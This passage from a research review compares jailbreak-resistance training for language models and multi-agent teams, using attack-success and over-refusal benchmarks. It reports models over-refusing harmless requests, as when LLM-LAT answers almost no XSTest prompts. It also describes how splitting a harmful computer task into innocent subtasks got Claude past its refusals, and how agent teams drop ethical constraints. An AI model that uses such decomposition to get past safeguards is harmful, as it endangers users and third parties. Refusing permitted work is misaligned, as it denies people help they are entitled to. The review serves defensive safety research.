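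These weights apply to rates, which produce very different counts when a service gets many more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 900 of 1,000 suspicious-looking requests are harmless and the WildJailbreak rates hold, full MAGIC would give about 20 harmful answers and refuse 29 harmless requests. Without the head start, the defender would give 8 harmful answers and refuse 112 harmless requests. Full MAGIC is better unless a harmful answer is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal, which is surely true of instructions that could help someone make a weapon but may not be true of a rude joke.

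The rankings of other joint systems depend less on the weights. WaltzRL beats the model trained alone on both averages, so no choice of $k$ reverses that result. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training on the fixed supervised set would beat self-play on WildJailbreak only if $k$ were above roughly 6 to 9 for the four ordinary models, or above 2.2 for the abliterated Llama.

### A model that passes one refusal test and fails another

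LLM-LAT, the single-agent method that left Llama refusing almost all of XSTest, is a form of latent adversarial training. It disturbs the model's internal activations in ways that provoke harmful answers, and trains the model to respond safely anyway. Liu and colleagues compared it with Self-RedTeam and with CircuitBreaker, another single-agent method that works on internal activations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

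| Method | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak benign compliance | XSTest benign compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.5 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| LLM-LAT | 13.8 | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| CircuitBreaker | 31.2 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
| Self-RedTeam with supervised data | 19.2 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |

(Self-RedTeam's figures come from a separate table in the paper and differ a little from those given earlier.)

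Reporting only WildJailbreak or only XSTest would have missed one of two over-refusal failures. LLM-LAT answered just one of the 250 XSTest prompts (0.4% compliance), but its harmonic mean on WildJailbreak alone is 0.84, close to Self-RedTeam's 0.86. Including XSTest in the formula lowers LLM-LAT's score to 0.01. MAGIC's no-game defender passed XSTest but refused half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

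Oddly, LLM-LAT's model answers most harmless requests that are elaborately disguised but almost none of the plainly worded ones on XSTest. Lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words rather than to the meaning of the request, could explain this. XSTest's prompts are built around alarming words, and a long role-play may surround such words with other text or avoid them.

This collapse is weak evidence against single-agent training in general. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same method kept 55.2% compliance on XSTest and an AlpacaEval win rate of 32.2%, close to the base model's 35.0%. Liu and colleagues describe both LLM-LAT and CircuitBreaker as sensitive to technical choices, such as which layers to modify, so better settings might have prevented much of the collapse. CircuitBreaker also preserved more helpfulness on Llama than Self-RedTeam. It gave more harmful answers than Self-RedTeam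 on WildJailbreak but far fewer on DAN (5.0% against 21.3%). On Qwen, however, CircuitBreaker had almost no effect on safety.

### Comparing curves instead of points

These studies report one attack success rate and one over-refusal rate for each arm, but most training methods could produce many such pairs. A developer can make the same method produce a more cautious or more permissive model by changing the penalty for refusing, the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, or when training stops.

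Two nearly identical baselines can differ widely in both attack success and benign compliance. Wen and colleagues' no-game defender and Liu and colleagues' Defender-Only model both started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on plain WildJailbreak requests with no attacker. On WildJailbreak, the first ended with 12.7% attack success and 49.6% benign compliance. The second, without supervised data, ended with 59.4% attack success and 98.5% benign compliance. Some of the gap comes from evaluation, since the two groups' measurements of attack success already differ by 16 points for the untrained model, but the difference grows to 47 points for the trained models.

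The recipes differ in several ways unrelated to the presence of a second agent. Liu and colleagues' model had to reason in writing before answering, and a KL penalty kept it closer to its starting point. Wen and colleagues omitted the penalty and used a stricter judge. The choice of baseline would therefore determine whether a joint system looks much safer or much more useful.

A better experiment would train every method several times with different refusal weights and plot attack success against over-refusal. In MAGIC's reward, for instance, raising the refusal weight from 0.5 to 2 would raise the threshold for refusing from a 25% chance of harm to 40%. If the joint method's curve lay below the single-agent curve throughout, the joint method would be better whatever weight a developer put on each error. If the curves crossed, each method would suit different uses. If they coincided, changing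 the reward weights could achieve the same results as adding the second agent.

The three MAGIC versions with an attacker could plausibly be points on one curve. Attack success on WildJailbreak rises from 8.0% in the version without a head start to 12.7% with the frozen attacker and 19.8% in full MAGIC, while over-refusal falls from 12.4% to 8.4% to 3.2%. At each step, over-refusal falls by a little under one point for every point that attack success rises.

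Without new training, an operator could match full MAGIC's 3.2% over-refusal rate by sending about 68% of requests, chosen at random, to the untrained base model and the rest to the frozen-attacker defender. Attack success would then be 52%, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC, so full MAGIC does much better than a mixture of the two models. A defender trained against the frozen attacker with a heavier penalty for refusing would be a stronger baseline, but Wen and colleagues' ablation does not include one.

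Something close to such a curve exists for tool-using agents. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Judge models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate, but the agent can cause harm in how it carries them out. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the records, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

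Plaut used DPO to train the models for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other in both orders, and for both at once. Across these configurations, the changes in safety and helpfulness fell near a single downward-sloping line, which accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both goals at once followed the same trade-off. The order of training mainly affected where on the line a model ended up. After later helpfulness training, 84% of the safety gain remained, while almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training.

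Agents can do better than the line by gathering information first and then acting safely, which typically earns 3 on both scales. The training data included attempts by models that did well on both, such as GPT-5.1, but Plaut's trained models did not learn those strategies. The combined configuration had fewer training examples than the others, and the study covers only one benchmark and one training algorithm. Single-agent training can also improve both measures at once, as it did in chat for Zhang and colleagues' single model.

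## Does training a whole team of agents together make the team safer than one model?

Joint training can make an unsafe team much safer, but no published experiment shows a jointly trained team beating a single model that received the same safety training. Joint training may only restore safety that was lost when the agents were combined into a team. Chen and colleagues made the most useful comparison so far, against a single model that had no extra training. When every agent started out safety-tuned, their trained chain of four agents was safer than that model on most tests, but their trained hierarchy was less safe on all of them.

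### How safe models form a less safe team

Arranging four copies of Qwen3-8B in a chain or a hierarchy raised attack success on both StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, the success rate was 44% for a single model, 79% for the chain and 89% for the hierarchy.

The drop in safety is much smaller on HarmBench. The lone model gave harmful answers to 27 of its 159 prompts, the chain to 28 and the hierarchy to 31. The HarmBench judge checks whether the final answer is harmful, while the other two scores only measure whether the system complied. The teams also refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts, 6.8% and 5.6% against the lone model's 12.8%. So forming a team made the model more compliant in general, and some of the extra compliance may have been harmless.

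The agents' instructions probably contributed to the team refusing less often. Chen and colleagues told the first agent in the chain to solve the question completely and commit to a specific answer. They told the second that its only job was to find errors, such as faulty algebra or wrong units. A single model given the same instructions might also have refused less often.

Dividing up a task can hide what makes it dangerous. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks with innocent-sounding instructions that lead to harm, such as running a script attached to a phishing email. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of tasks. The figure rose to 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the work and Claude operated the computer. It was still about 91% when Claude filled both roles, so GPT-5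 was not the main cause of the increase.

Ding and colleagues then retested Claude alone on 43 tasks that it had refused alone but not in the team. It caused harm on 27.9% of the tasks when given the user's original instruction and on 79.1% when given GPT-5's list of subtasks. The subtasks therefore undermined its safety behaviour even without other agents. The effect is probably smaller on a typical task, because these 43 were chosen for the difference between Claude's behaviour alone and in the team.

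Similar failures occur without any harmful request. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical guidelines. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole problem.

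A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, largely closed the safety gap between teams and single agents without any training. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Catching nearly every case conflicted with keeping costs down. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview built the program than when a single copy did. Making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, and having the coordinator write a safety specification, brought teams back to the single-agent range. Group chats and mutual review did not do so reliably. The study covers only Claude models, and the same remedy only partly closed the gap for one model on a second task.

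Changing a team's structure can also make it less safe. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), one model hands subtasks to others, and a defence called accountability tracing cut DeepSeek's rate of harmful delegation from 65.3% to 6.1%. But it raised GPT-5's rate of fully carrying out harmful tasks from 36.7% to 53.1%. Still, instructions and roles are easy to change, so a trained team should have to beat a well-organised untrained one.

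### How Chen and colleagues train a team

The chain has a solver, a verifier, a corrector and a decider. The hierarchy has three analyzers that work independently and a synthesizer that combines their answers. Chen and colleagues train every role on 380 harmful requests and 300 ordinary exam questions. They report that a team trained without the exam questions learns to refuse everything.

For each prompt, the team produces up to eight complete conversations. A conversation succeeds if its final answer to a harmful request is harmless, or its final answer to an exam question is correct. An agent's message counts as good only if the conversation succeeds and the message itself is acceptable, so an agent gets no credit for harmful text that a later agent removes. DPO then makes each role's good messages more likely than its bad ones.

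In the centralised version, one trainer pools the examples from all four roles and updates one set of added weights that they share. In the distributed version, each role trains its own copy of those weights on its own examples, and the copies are periodically brought back into agreement. The method is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three updates:

$$x_i\leftarrow\arg\min_x\Big\{f_i(x)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x-(z-u_i)\|^2\Big\}$$

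$$z\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i+u_i),\qquad u_i\leftarrow u_i+x_i-z$$

$x_i$ is role $i$'s copy of the weights, $f_i$ is its training loss, $z$ is the shared set of weights, and $u_i$ accumulates the copy's past differences from $z$. The constant $\rho$ sets how strongly each copy is pulled towards $z$.

As an invented example, suppose one weight has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 in the four copies after the first round. The agreed value is their average, 3, and the recorded disagreements are −2, −1, 0 and 3. In the next round, the copies are pulled towards $z-u_i$, which is 5, 4, 3 and 0. Each copy that was above or below the average is now pulled towards a value on the other side of it, which discourages the copies from drifting apart in the same way again.

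This method is mainly useful when the agents run on different machines or belong to different organisations. The two versions give similar safety results. Their HarmBench scores differ by at most 1.3 points in all four teams, and the largest gap on any safety test is 7 points.

### What the training repairs

Chen and colleagues also test teams with one unaligned agent, meaning one that runs a version of Qwen3-8B with the refusal behaviour removed. The table gives their results for centralised training as percentages. The first four columns are attack success rates, XSTest is the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and MATH-500 is accuracy on mathematics problems.

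| System | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench harmful prompts | XSTest refusals | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safety-tuned model, no extra training | 17.0 | 59.1 | 44.0 | 21.4 | 12.8 | 77.4 |
| Safety-tuned chain, untrained | 17.6 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 24.2 | 6.8 | 83.0 |
| Safety-tuned chain, trained | 9.4 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 83.0 |
| Safety-tuned hierarchy, untrained | 19.5 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 27.2 | 5.6 | 81.2 |
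| Safety-tuned hierarchy, trained | 18.2 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 25.0 | 6.4 | 81.8 |
| Chain with unaligned solver, untrained | 42.8 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 43.0 | 6.4 | 81.2 |
| Chain with unaligned solver, trained | 25.8 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 25.9 | 11.2 | 79.6 |
| Hierarchy with unaligned synthesizer, untrained | 52.8 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 63.5 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Hierarchy with unaligned synthesizer, trained | 25.2 | 42.2 | 42.0 | 30.2 | 15.2 | 81.2 |

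Training lowers attack success in every team and on every test. On HarmBench, it reverses about two thirds of the increase in attack success caused by the unaligned solver and five sixths of that caused by the unaligned synthesizer. Mathematical accuracy hardly changes, but refusals of harmless prompts nearly double in both teams with an unaligned agent. Training rewards the team for answering exam questions, but these don't look dangerous, so the team gets little practice at telling harmless prompts that contain alarming words from harmful requests.

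In an untrained chain, an unaligned agent does the most damage as the solver. HarmBench attack success is 42.8% with an unaligned solver, but at most 20.8% with an unaligned agent in any one of the other three positions. A chain of only unaligned agents reaches 54.7%, compared with 73.0% for one unaligned model alone. So a team can be safer than one of its members alone, at least when that member has no safeguards.

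The repair includes retraining the unaligned agent. This suits an operator who controls that agent's weights and finds that it was badly trained. If an outsider controls the agent, the operator can't retrain it, so the other agents would have to resist its messages. This experiment doesn't show whether they could.

The size of the improvement also varies. When Chen and colleagues trained a three-agent chain with an unaligned solver, HarmBench attack success fell by only 5.0 points with centralised training and 3.1 points with distributed training. For the four-agent chain, it fell by about 17 points with either method.

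They also tested whether the agents' updates need coordinating. In the teams with an unaligned agent, they trained each role's weights separately and never brought the copies into agreement. HarmBench attack success fell only from 42.8% to 41.5% in the chain, but from 52.8% to 34.6% in the hierarchy. Full distributed training lowered it to 25.2% in the chain and 26.4% in the hierarchy. Separate updates therefore achieved 7% of the full improvement in the chain and 69% in the hierarchy.

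This supports sharing what the roles learn, but the advantage might come from more data rather than from coordination. The examples are balanced across the four roles, so a copy that never shares its updates learns from only a quarter of them. However, a version that averaged the copies but kept no record of past disagreement did no better than separate training, so access to the other roles' updates was not enough.

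### Is the trained team safer than one model?

Training the safety-tuned chain together makes it safer than a single model that gets no further training. The centrally trained chain has lower attack success on all four tests, refuses fewer harmless prompts and solves more mathematics problems. The distributed version is nearly as good, but it complies with 47% of JailbreakBench's requests, slightly more than the single model's 44%.

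The safety-tuned hierarchy is still less safe than the lone model on all four tests, by more than 20 points on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues do not explain why training helped it so little. It may have had few bad messages to learn from because most of its conversations already counted as harmless during training, although the chain started with a similar HarmBench score and improved far more.

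Oddly, after training, the hierarchy is much safer on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench if it started with an unaligned synthesizer, but it is less safe on HarmBench and refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts. Larger initial failures may have pushed it further towards refusing. Neither team that started with an unaligned agent beats the lone safety-tuned model on HarmBench or OR-Bench.

None of these comparisons shows that joint training beats single-agent safety fine-tuning, because none includes a single model trained on the same 680 prompts as the team. The single model they use is Qwen3-8B as released.

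A lone model given the same training could be hard to beat. Centralised training cut the safety-tuned chain's attack success rate by about 47% on StrongREJECT and 46% on HarmBench. If it cut the lone model's rates by the same proportions, they would fall to about 31% and 9%, compared with 43% and 9% for the trained chain. This is a crude estimate, since the training could work better or worse on one model. It might also make the lone model refuse more often, when it already refused more often than the chain. A developer might still prefer the chain because it is more accurate in mathematics, and making it safe would then be worthwhile even if a lone model were safer.

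### Two teams trained against attacks

In *Evo-MARL*, Pan and colleagues add attacks to the GRPO training of a three-agent chain. In each training round, they insert an attack prompt into the response of one randomly chosen agent and the responses of all the agents after it. The team earns 1 point for a safe final answer and another 0.5 for a correct one, with penalties for failures.

The results below are percentages, with attack success in the first three columns and accuracy in the last.

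| Team | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B models, untrained | 22.6 | 69 | 17 | 43 |
| 1.5B models, trained | 17.4 | 48 | 13 | 48 |
| 3B models, untrained | 51.7 | 76 | 43 | 57 |
| 3B models, trained | 46.5 | 68 | 36 | 60 |
| 7B models, untrained | 24.0 | 36 | 44 | 65 |

Training improves safety and accuracy at both sizes, but the choice of model often matters more. On JailBreakV and MultiJail, attacks succeed at least twice as often against the trained 3B team as against the untrained 1.5B team. On the first two tests, the agents decide whether to agree with an answer from another, easily manipulated model, and only attacks that have already succeeded against that model count. These scores therefore measure how often a team endorses a bad answer, so they can't be compared with the usual HarmBench scores for a model answering alone.

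Since its only baselines are untrained teams, *Evo-MARL* supports only the claim that training improves a team.

*AdvEvo-MARL*, which Pan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trains the attackers too. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of disguised harmful requests. Then the attackers and three task agents, each with separate model weights, train against one another. Each task agent earns reward for its own response as well as the team's final output, because a safe final output can hide an unsafe contribution. In the reward, safety counts twice as much as task performance for the first half of training and half as much for the second.

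The tests cover three kinds of attack: giving one agent a malicious personality, inserting harmful text into messages between agents, and altering the user's instructions. The agents work in a chain, a tree where two agents report to a third, or a fully connected group. The baselines are ordinary Qwen2.5 teams, teams whose members check their own inputs, and teams with an added guard agent that corrects malicious messages. The results also include teams of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

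The table averages Pan and colleagues' attack success rates over the seven test conditions for each structure. The first four rows use 7-billion-parameter models.

| Team | Chain | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Agents check their own inputs | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| Guard agent added | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Jointly trained | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
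| Untrained GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The jointly trained team is the safest of the Qwen teams in all three structures, but adding a guard agent achieves 83% to 91% of the same reduction. With 3-billion-parameter models in the fully connected group, the guard and joint training are nearly equal, at 8.0% and 7.6%. Pan and colleagues object that a guard requires extra computation and leaves the team exposed if an attacker compromises the guard. Joint training avoids both problems, which may justify it even where it is only slightly safer than a guard.

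A team can produce a safe final output even when some of its agents behave unsafely. In one test of the fully connected 7B team, harmful text inserted into the agents' messages led to a harmful final output on 3.3% of mathematics problems, but 45.2% of agents behaved unsafely at some point. The final output may be all that matters for a chatbot, but if the agents can send emails or run code, an unsafe action may do harm before another agent can correct it.

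The GPT-4o-mini teams received no joint safety training, yet they come close to the trained Qwen teams in the chain and tree and do much better in the fully connected group. GPT-4o-mini is a different and probably more capable model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its safety tuning. The results do show that a team can resist these attacks without joint training.

Pan and colleagues' comparison of their team with individually trained defenders comes closest to isolating the value of joint training. They report that joint training improved robustness by 12% and task performance by 4% against agents with malicious personalities, which they attribute to collaborative defence. They report the same two figures for training against attackers that learn instead of a fixed pool of prompts. They say little about how they trained the individual defenders, so it is unclear whether those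 defenders faced the same attacks or had as much practice.

Even if that result holds, it concerns individually trained agents working as a team. *AdvEvo-MARL* never tests a safety-tuned model answering alone. It also measures usefulness with mathematics, coding and science questions, which would not show whether the trained agents refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

### How to test the stronger claim

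Some of the missing evidence would take little effort to collect. All four agents in Chen and colleagues' trained teams use the same added weights, so the researchers could attach those weights to one copy of Qwen3-8B and run the same test prompts. The agents in *Evo-MARL* also share weights, which would allow a similar test. If the single copy were as safe as the team, the gain would come from what each agent had learned, and deploying several agents would add nothing to safety.

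That test would not show whether the weights had to come from team training. A second arm would train one model from the start on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues apparently collected their safety examples using stricter instructions, then trained the agents to behave the same way under ordinary ones. The second arm should do the same, since this technique doesn't require a team. An untrained team that kept the stricter instructions would also be a useful baseline.

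*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives one reason to think that a team could learn something its members cannot learn alone. It studies agents that exchange internal numerical signals instead of text. Training only the links between these agents on harmless tasks, with the agents' own weights fixed, could change how the system responded to harmful requests. Training the links further with a safety objective reduced harmful compliance. In such a system, single-agent safety fine-tuning would leave out the links, which partly determine the team's behaviour. But the teams that Chen and Pan trained communicate in ordinary text, which a single model can also learn to handle by practising on saved messages from other agents.

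## Were compute and data equal?

Compute and data were rarely equal. The WaltzRL pair had twice as many trainable parameters as the single model it beat, and it made more than twice as many model calls per answer. Self-RedTeam took up to 48% longer to train than its fixed-set baseline, although the extra time probably explains little of its lead. The gaps were widest between systems from different research groups. AdvGame may have used more than 60 times as much GPU time as one of the Self-RedTeam models in the same table.

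### What researchers can hold equal

"Compute" and "data" cover at least eight quantities, and two systems can match on one while differing on the rest.

| Budget | What it counts | What can still differ when it is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Seed requests used in training | The number of texts the models write for each prompt |
| Generated samples | Texts the models write during training | How many of them train the model that users get |
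| Gradient updates per model | Times that training adjusts one model's weights | The number of models |
| Trainable parameters | Weights that training can change | What the models learned before safety training |
| Judge calls | Verdicts requested from the judge model | The size and accuracy of the judge |
| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish | The number and type of GPUs |
| Tuning effort | Trial runs used to choose settings | How sensitive each method is to its settings |
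| Tokens per deployed answer | Text processed each time a user asks something | The size of the model that processes it |

The next table shows how differently four joint systems use a single seed prompt. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are based on either the number of prompts or the published batch size times the number of training steps.

| System | Rewrites or criticisms per seed | Answers per seed | Judge calls per seed | Answers the deployed answering model learns from |
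|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 0.5 on average | 1 | 1 | 26,000 |
| AdvGame | 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 128,000 |
| MAGIC, defender's turn | 1 | 4 | 4 | 27,000 |
| MAGIC, attacker's turn | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| WaltzRL, second stage | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | Up to 10,000 |

AdvGame uses the most compute per seed because Paulus and colleagues use the judge to check faithfulness as well as to compare answers and rewrites.

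If a researcher gave AdvGame and Self-RedTeam the same 26,000 seeds, AdvGame's defender would learn from up to 104,000 answers and Self-RedTeam's from 26,000. If the researcher instead matched the number of answers at 26,000, AdvGame would get about 6,500 seeds, and its defender would see a narrower range of requests. Either choice is valid, depending on what the researcher wants to compare.

AdvGame's comparison of a learning attacker with a fixed one is among the better matched. The fixed attacker still generates rewrites throughout training, and both versions had the same limit of 48 hours or 1,000 steps. Unequal compute therefore probably doesn't explain the finding that training against a fixed attacker preserves most of the safety gain.

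### Self-RedTeam's training time

Liu and colleagues give the clearest accounts of any of these groups. Each run used four H200 GPUs, and the times were as follows:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 1h 51m | 1h 33m |
| Self-play | 2h 43m | 2h 14m |
| Fixed set with supervised data | 3h 35m | 2h 35m |
| Self-play with supervised data | 3h 33m | 2h 59m |

Without supervised data, self-play takes 47% longer on Llama and 44% longer on Qwen. Liu and colleagues give the range as 44 to 48% and attribute the extra time to a 50% increase in training samples. The increase is 50% because every seed leads to one defender answer and half the seeds also lead to an attacker rewrite, for an average of 1.5 samples per seed.

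The attacker writes all of the extra samples. The defender writes one answer per seed in both arms, so it trains on the same number of answers. But the two roles share weights, so the jointly trained model also learns from about 13,000 attacks that the fixed-set model never writes.

With supervised data, the time gap disappears on Llama, which Liu and colleagues cite as a sign of efficiency, but on Qwen self-play still takes 15% longer. They don't explain the change on Llama, and the timings are odd. Adding the supervised data on Llama adds about 50 minutes to self-play but about 105 minutes to the fixed-set arm. On Qwen it adds 45 and 63 minutes, respectively.

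Both arms use the same 30,000 supervised examples, which should add about the same time to each. If they added 50 minutes, self-play on Llama would still take a third longer than the fixed set. Something else must have slowed the fixed-set runs, perhaps longer answers or a busier machine. The similar times of 3h 33m and 3h 35m are therefore poor evidence that the attacker adds no training time.

Even so, the extra time probably explains little of self-play's safety advantage. The fixed-set defender had almost nothing left to learn from plain requests, so 45% more of them would hardly have helped. On Llama with supervised data, where the times are equal, self-play still has the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak. The inequality in data is more serious, because only the self-play defender saw disguised prompts.

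In one respect the accounting favours joint training. On Llama, the attacker adds about 52 minutes on four GPUs, or 3.5 GPU-hours, and produces thousands of new disguised prompts. A fixed set of disguised prompts also takes work to make, but that work is easy to overlook because someone else has already done it. WildJailbreak's came from a separate project that collected tactics from real chats and had models apply them.

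The supervised data is fair to both arms, since neither learned from a stronger model.

### What the WaltzRL pair cost to train

Zhang and colleagues trained WaltzRL on 20,000 prompts, 10,000 for the feedback agent alone and 10,000 for both agents. With batches of 32 and one pass through the data, the feedback agent would get about 625 updates and the conversation agent about 313.

They do not report how many prompts the single-model baseline saw. There are two natural choices:

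- With 10,000 prompts, the lone model gets as many updates as the conversation agent, but the pair as a whole has seen twice as much data.
- With 20,000 prompts, the data is equal, but the lone model gets twice as many updates as the conversation agent.

The pair uses more compute either way. It writes two or three texts per prompt (a draft, a criticism and sometimes a revision), or 40,000 to 60,000 in total. A lone model that writes one answer per prompt would produce 10,000 or 20,000. The pair also has 16 billion trainable parameters, compared with the lone model's 8 billion.

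One of Zhang and colleagues' other experiments does hold the prompts equal. They ran both stages on all 20,000 prompts but kept the conversation agent frozen throughout. Combined with the version that skips the second stage, it separates the effect of more training from the effect of training both agents:

| Version | Prompts | Agents that learn | WildJailbreak attack success | OR-Bench refusals |
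|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 10,000 | Feedback agent | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Both stages, conversation agent frozen | 20,000 | Feedback agent | 8.1% | 22.4% |
| Full WaltzRL | 20,000 | Both | 4.6% | 9.9% |

The second stage appears to cut attack success by 7.1 points and refusals by 25.2, but 3.6 and 12.7 of those points remain when only the feedback agent learns. About half of the benefit therefore comes from more prompts and the change of reward, and the other half from letting the conversation agent learn too. Unequal data cannot explain that second half, but it could come from the extra trainable weights, or from ordinary safety training of the conversation agent that would have worked without a partner.

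### What each answer costs

An attacker-defender game has no extra cost after training, because only the defender is deployed. A cooperative pair pays for its second agent with every answer. If $f$ is the share of drafts that the feedback agent flags for revision, the expected number of model calls (draft, check and possible revision) is

$$1+1+f=2+f$$

The trained feedback agent flags 6.7% of the time on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests and 43.1% on OR-Bench, so the pair averages 2.07 and 2.43 calls per request, while the lone model makes one. Training reduces the pair's calls on ordinary requests, where the untrained pair averaged 2.43.

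Zhang and colleagues compare the delay to that of a safeguard model, which also checks every answer. The comparison is right about the number of calls, but a safeguard can return a short verdict, whereas the feedback agent writes out reasoning and advice. In their example about disguising a source of income, the feedback on a 14-word draft refusal ran to about 130 words.

The number of calls is therefore a rough measure of compute. Suppose a user's prompt has 100 tokens, and each draft or revision has 300. The feedback agent receives 600 tokens of instructions and writes 150 tokens, of which 75 are advice. These lengths are invented, but the flagging rates are measured.

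| Measure | Lone model | Pair, ordinary requests | Pair, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 2.07 | 2.43 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 470 | 579 |
| Tokens read and written | 400 | 1,602 | 1,884 |

On ordinary requests, the pair uses 1.6, 2.1 or 4.0 times as much compute as the lone model, depending on the measure. Processing input usually takes less compute than generating output, and an operator can store the processed instructions between requests, so the true ratio is probably well below 4.

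This extra compute at run time soon exceeds the compute used in training. A service that answers a million ordinary requests a day would make 1.07 million extra calls a day. In under an hour and a half, those calls would produce more texts than the pair wrote during training. The extra compute may be proportionally smaller for large models, since a small feedback agent could check a much larger conversation agent, but Zhang and colleagues tested only two agents of the same size.

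A single model could use the same budget in several ways. It could check and revise its own draft, which would take the same number of calls with half the weights in memory. It could also write two answers and let a selector choose the safer one. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers attack $i$ harmfully. If the two attempts are independent, both are harmful with probability $p_i^2$. The lone model's average $p_i$ is 12.2%, which puts the average of $p_i^2$ somewhere between two extremes:

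$$0.122^2\approx 1.5\%\quad\text{and}\quad 12.2\%$$

The low figure applies if every attack is equally likely to succeed, and the high one if some attacks always succeed and the rest never do. WaltzRL's 3.7% lies between them, so even with a perfect selector we can't tell which system would do better. Sampling ten responses to each attack from the lone model would narrow the range considerably.

A third option is a larger model. Liu and colleagues' fixed-set results give a rough idea of how much doubling the size helps. Going from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B lowers attack success by 40% on WildGuardTest and 51% on DAN, but only 11% on WildJailbreak. WaltzRL's average attack success is 70% below the lone model's. If Llama behaved like Qwen, a model twice the size would close only part of that gap.

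Zhang and colleagues do report one single-model system with a similar number of calls, the trained model with Llama Guard 4 attached. It makes two calls per answer, and the classifier has 12 billion parameters, more than the feedback agent. WaltzRL still makes fewer errors of both kinds, so a second call isn't enough by itself to match it.

### When two models take turns

MAGIC has a different problem, because its attacker and defender take turns learning, 15 steps at a time. Wen and colleagues start with the defender and stop training at step 200. If those 200 steps include both roles, the defender learns for about 105 steps and the attacker for 95.

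Wen and colleagues' list of training settings does not include the number of steps for the frozen-attacker arm. If that arm also ran for 200 steps, its defender got nearly twice as many updates as the defender in full MAGIC. If it stopped after 105, both defenders got the same number of updates, but full MAGIC ran for almost twice as many steps.

The frozen-attacker defender's longer training may account for some of its low AlpacaEval win rate, because without a KL penalty, more updates could further reduce its helpfulness.

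But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. The version without a head start also alternates between roles, and it lost helpfulness too.

MAGIC's data is unequal too. Before the game, its attacker trained on 8,800 disguised harmful prompts, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 20,000 harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-Max had disguised. Both of those models are much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter models in the game. The no-game defender got none of this material, even indirectly. Training it directly on those 20,000 examples would be an obvious and easy remedy to test for its over-refusal.

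The borrowed text is probably not the main reason MAGIC refuses less. The version without a head start didn't use that text, yet achieved about four fifths of full MAGIC's improvement over the no-game defender in answering WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

### Comparisons between research groups

The inequalities are larger when one group tests its system against another group's. Paulus and colleagues chose AdvGame's settings after what they call extensive tuning, and allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. For Qwen2.5-7B, their Self-RedTeam baseline was Liu and colleagues' released model, which took about 12 GPU-hours to train if it followed the published recipe. AdvGame's judges were also larger, at 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 70 billion for Llama, compared with 7 billion for WildGuard.

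Paulus and colleagues' GRPO version helps show how much the extra resources matter. It is the closest of their variants to Self-RedTeam, but it had the larger GPU allowance, separate weights and AdvGame's rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, its lead over Self-RedTeam is less than a fifth of full AdvGame's on HarmBench and DAN, but 58% of it on WildJailbreak. So extra resources alone probably don't explain most of AdvGame's lead on HarmBench and DAN, but they could explain much of it on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that a better search for settings might have improved the GRPO version.

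The WildJailbreak comparison is further complicated because Paulus and colleagues set aside some of that dataset's disguised prompts for validation. Their defender did not train on these prompts, but the prompts could have influenced their choice of settings.

For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam baseline themselves from the public code, and the result looks quite unlike the original. The table gives the change from each group's own measurement of the untrained Llama, in percentage points:

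| Self-RedTeam on Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak benign compliance | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
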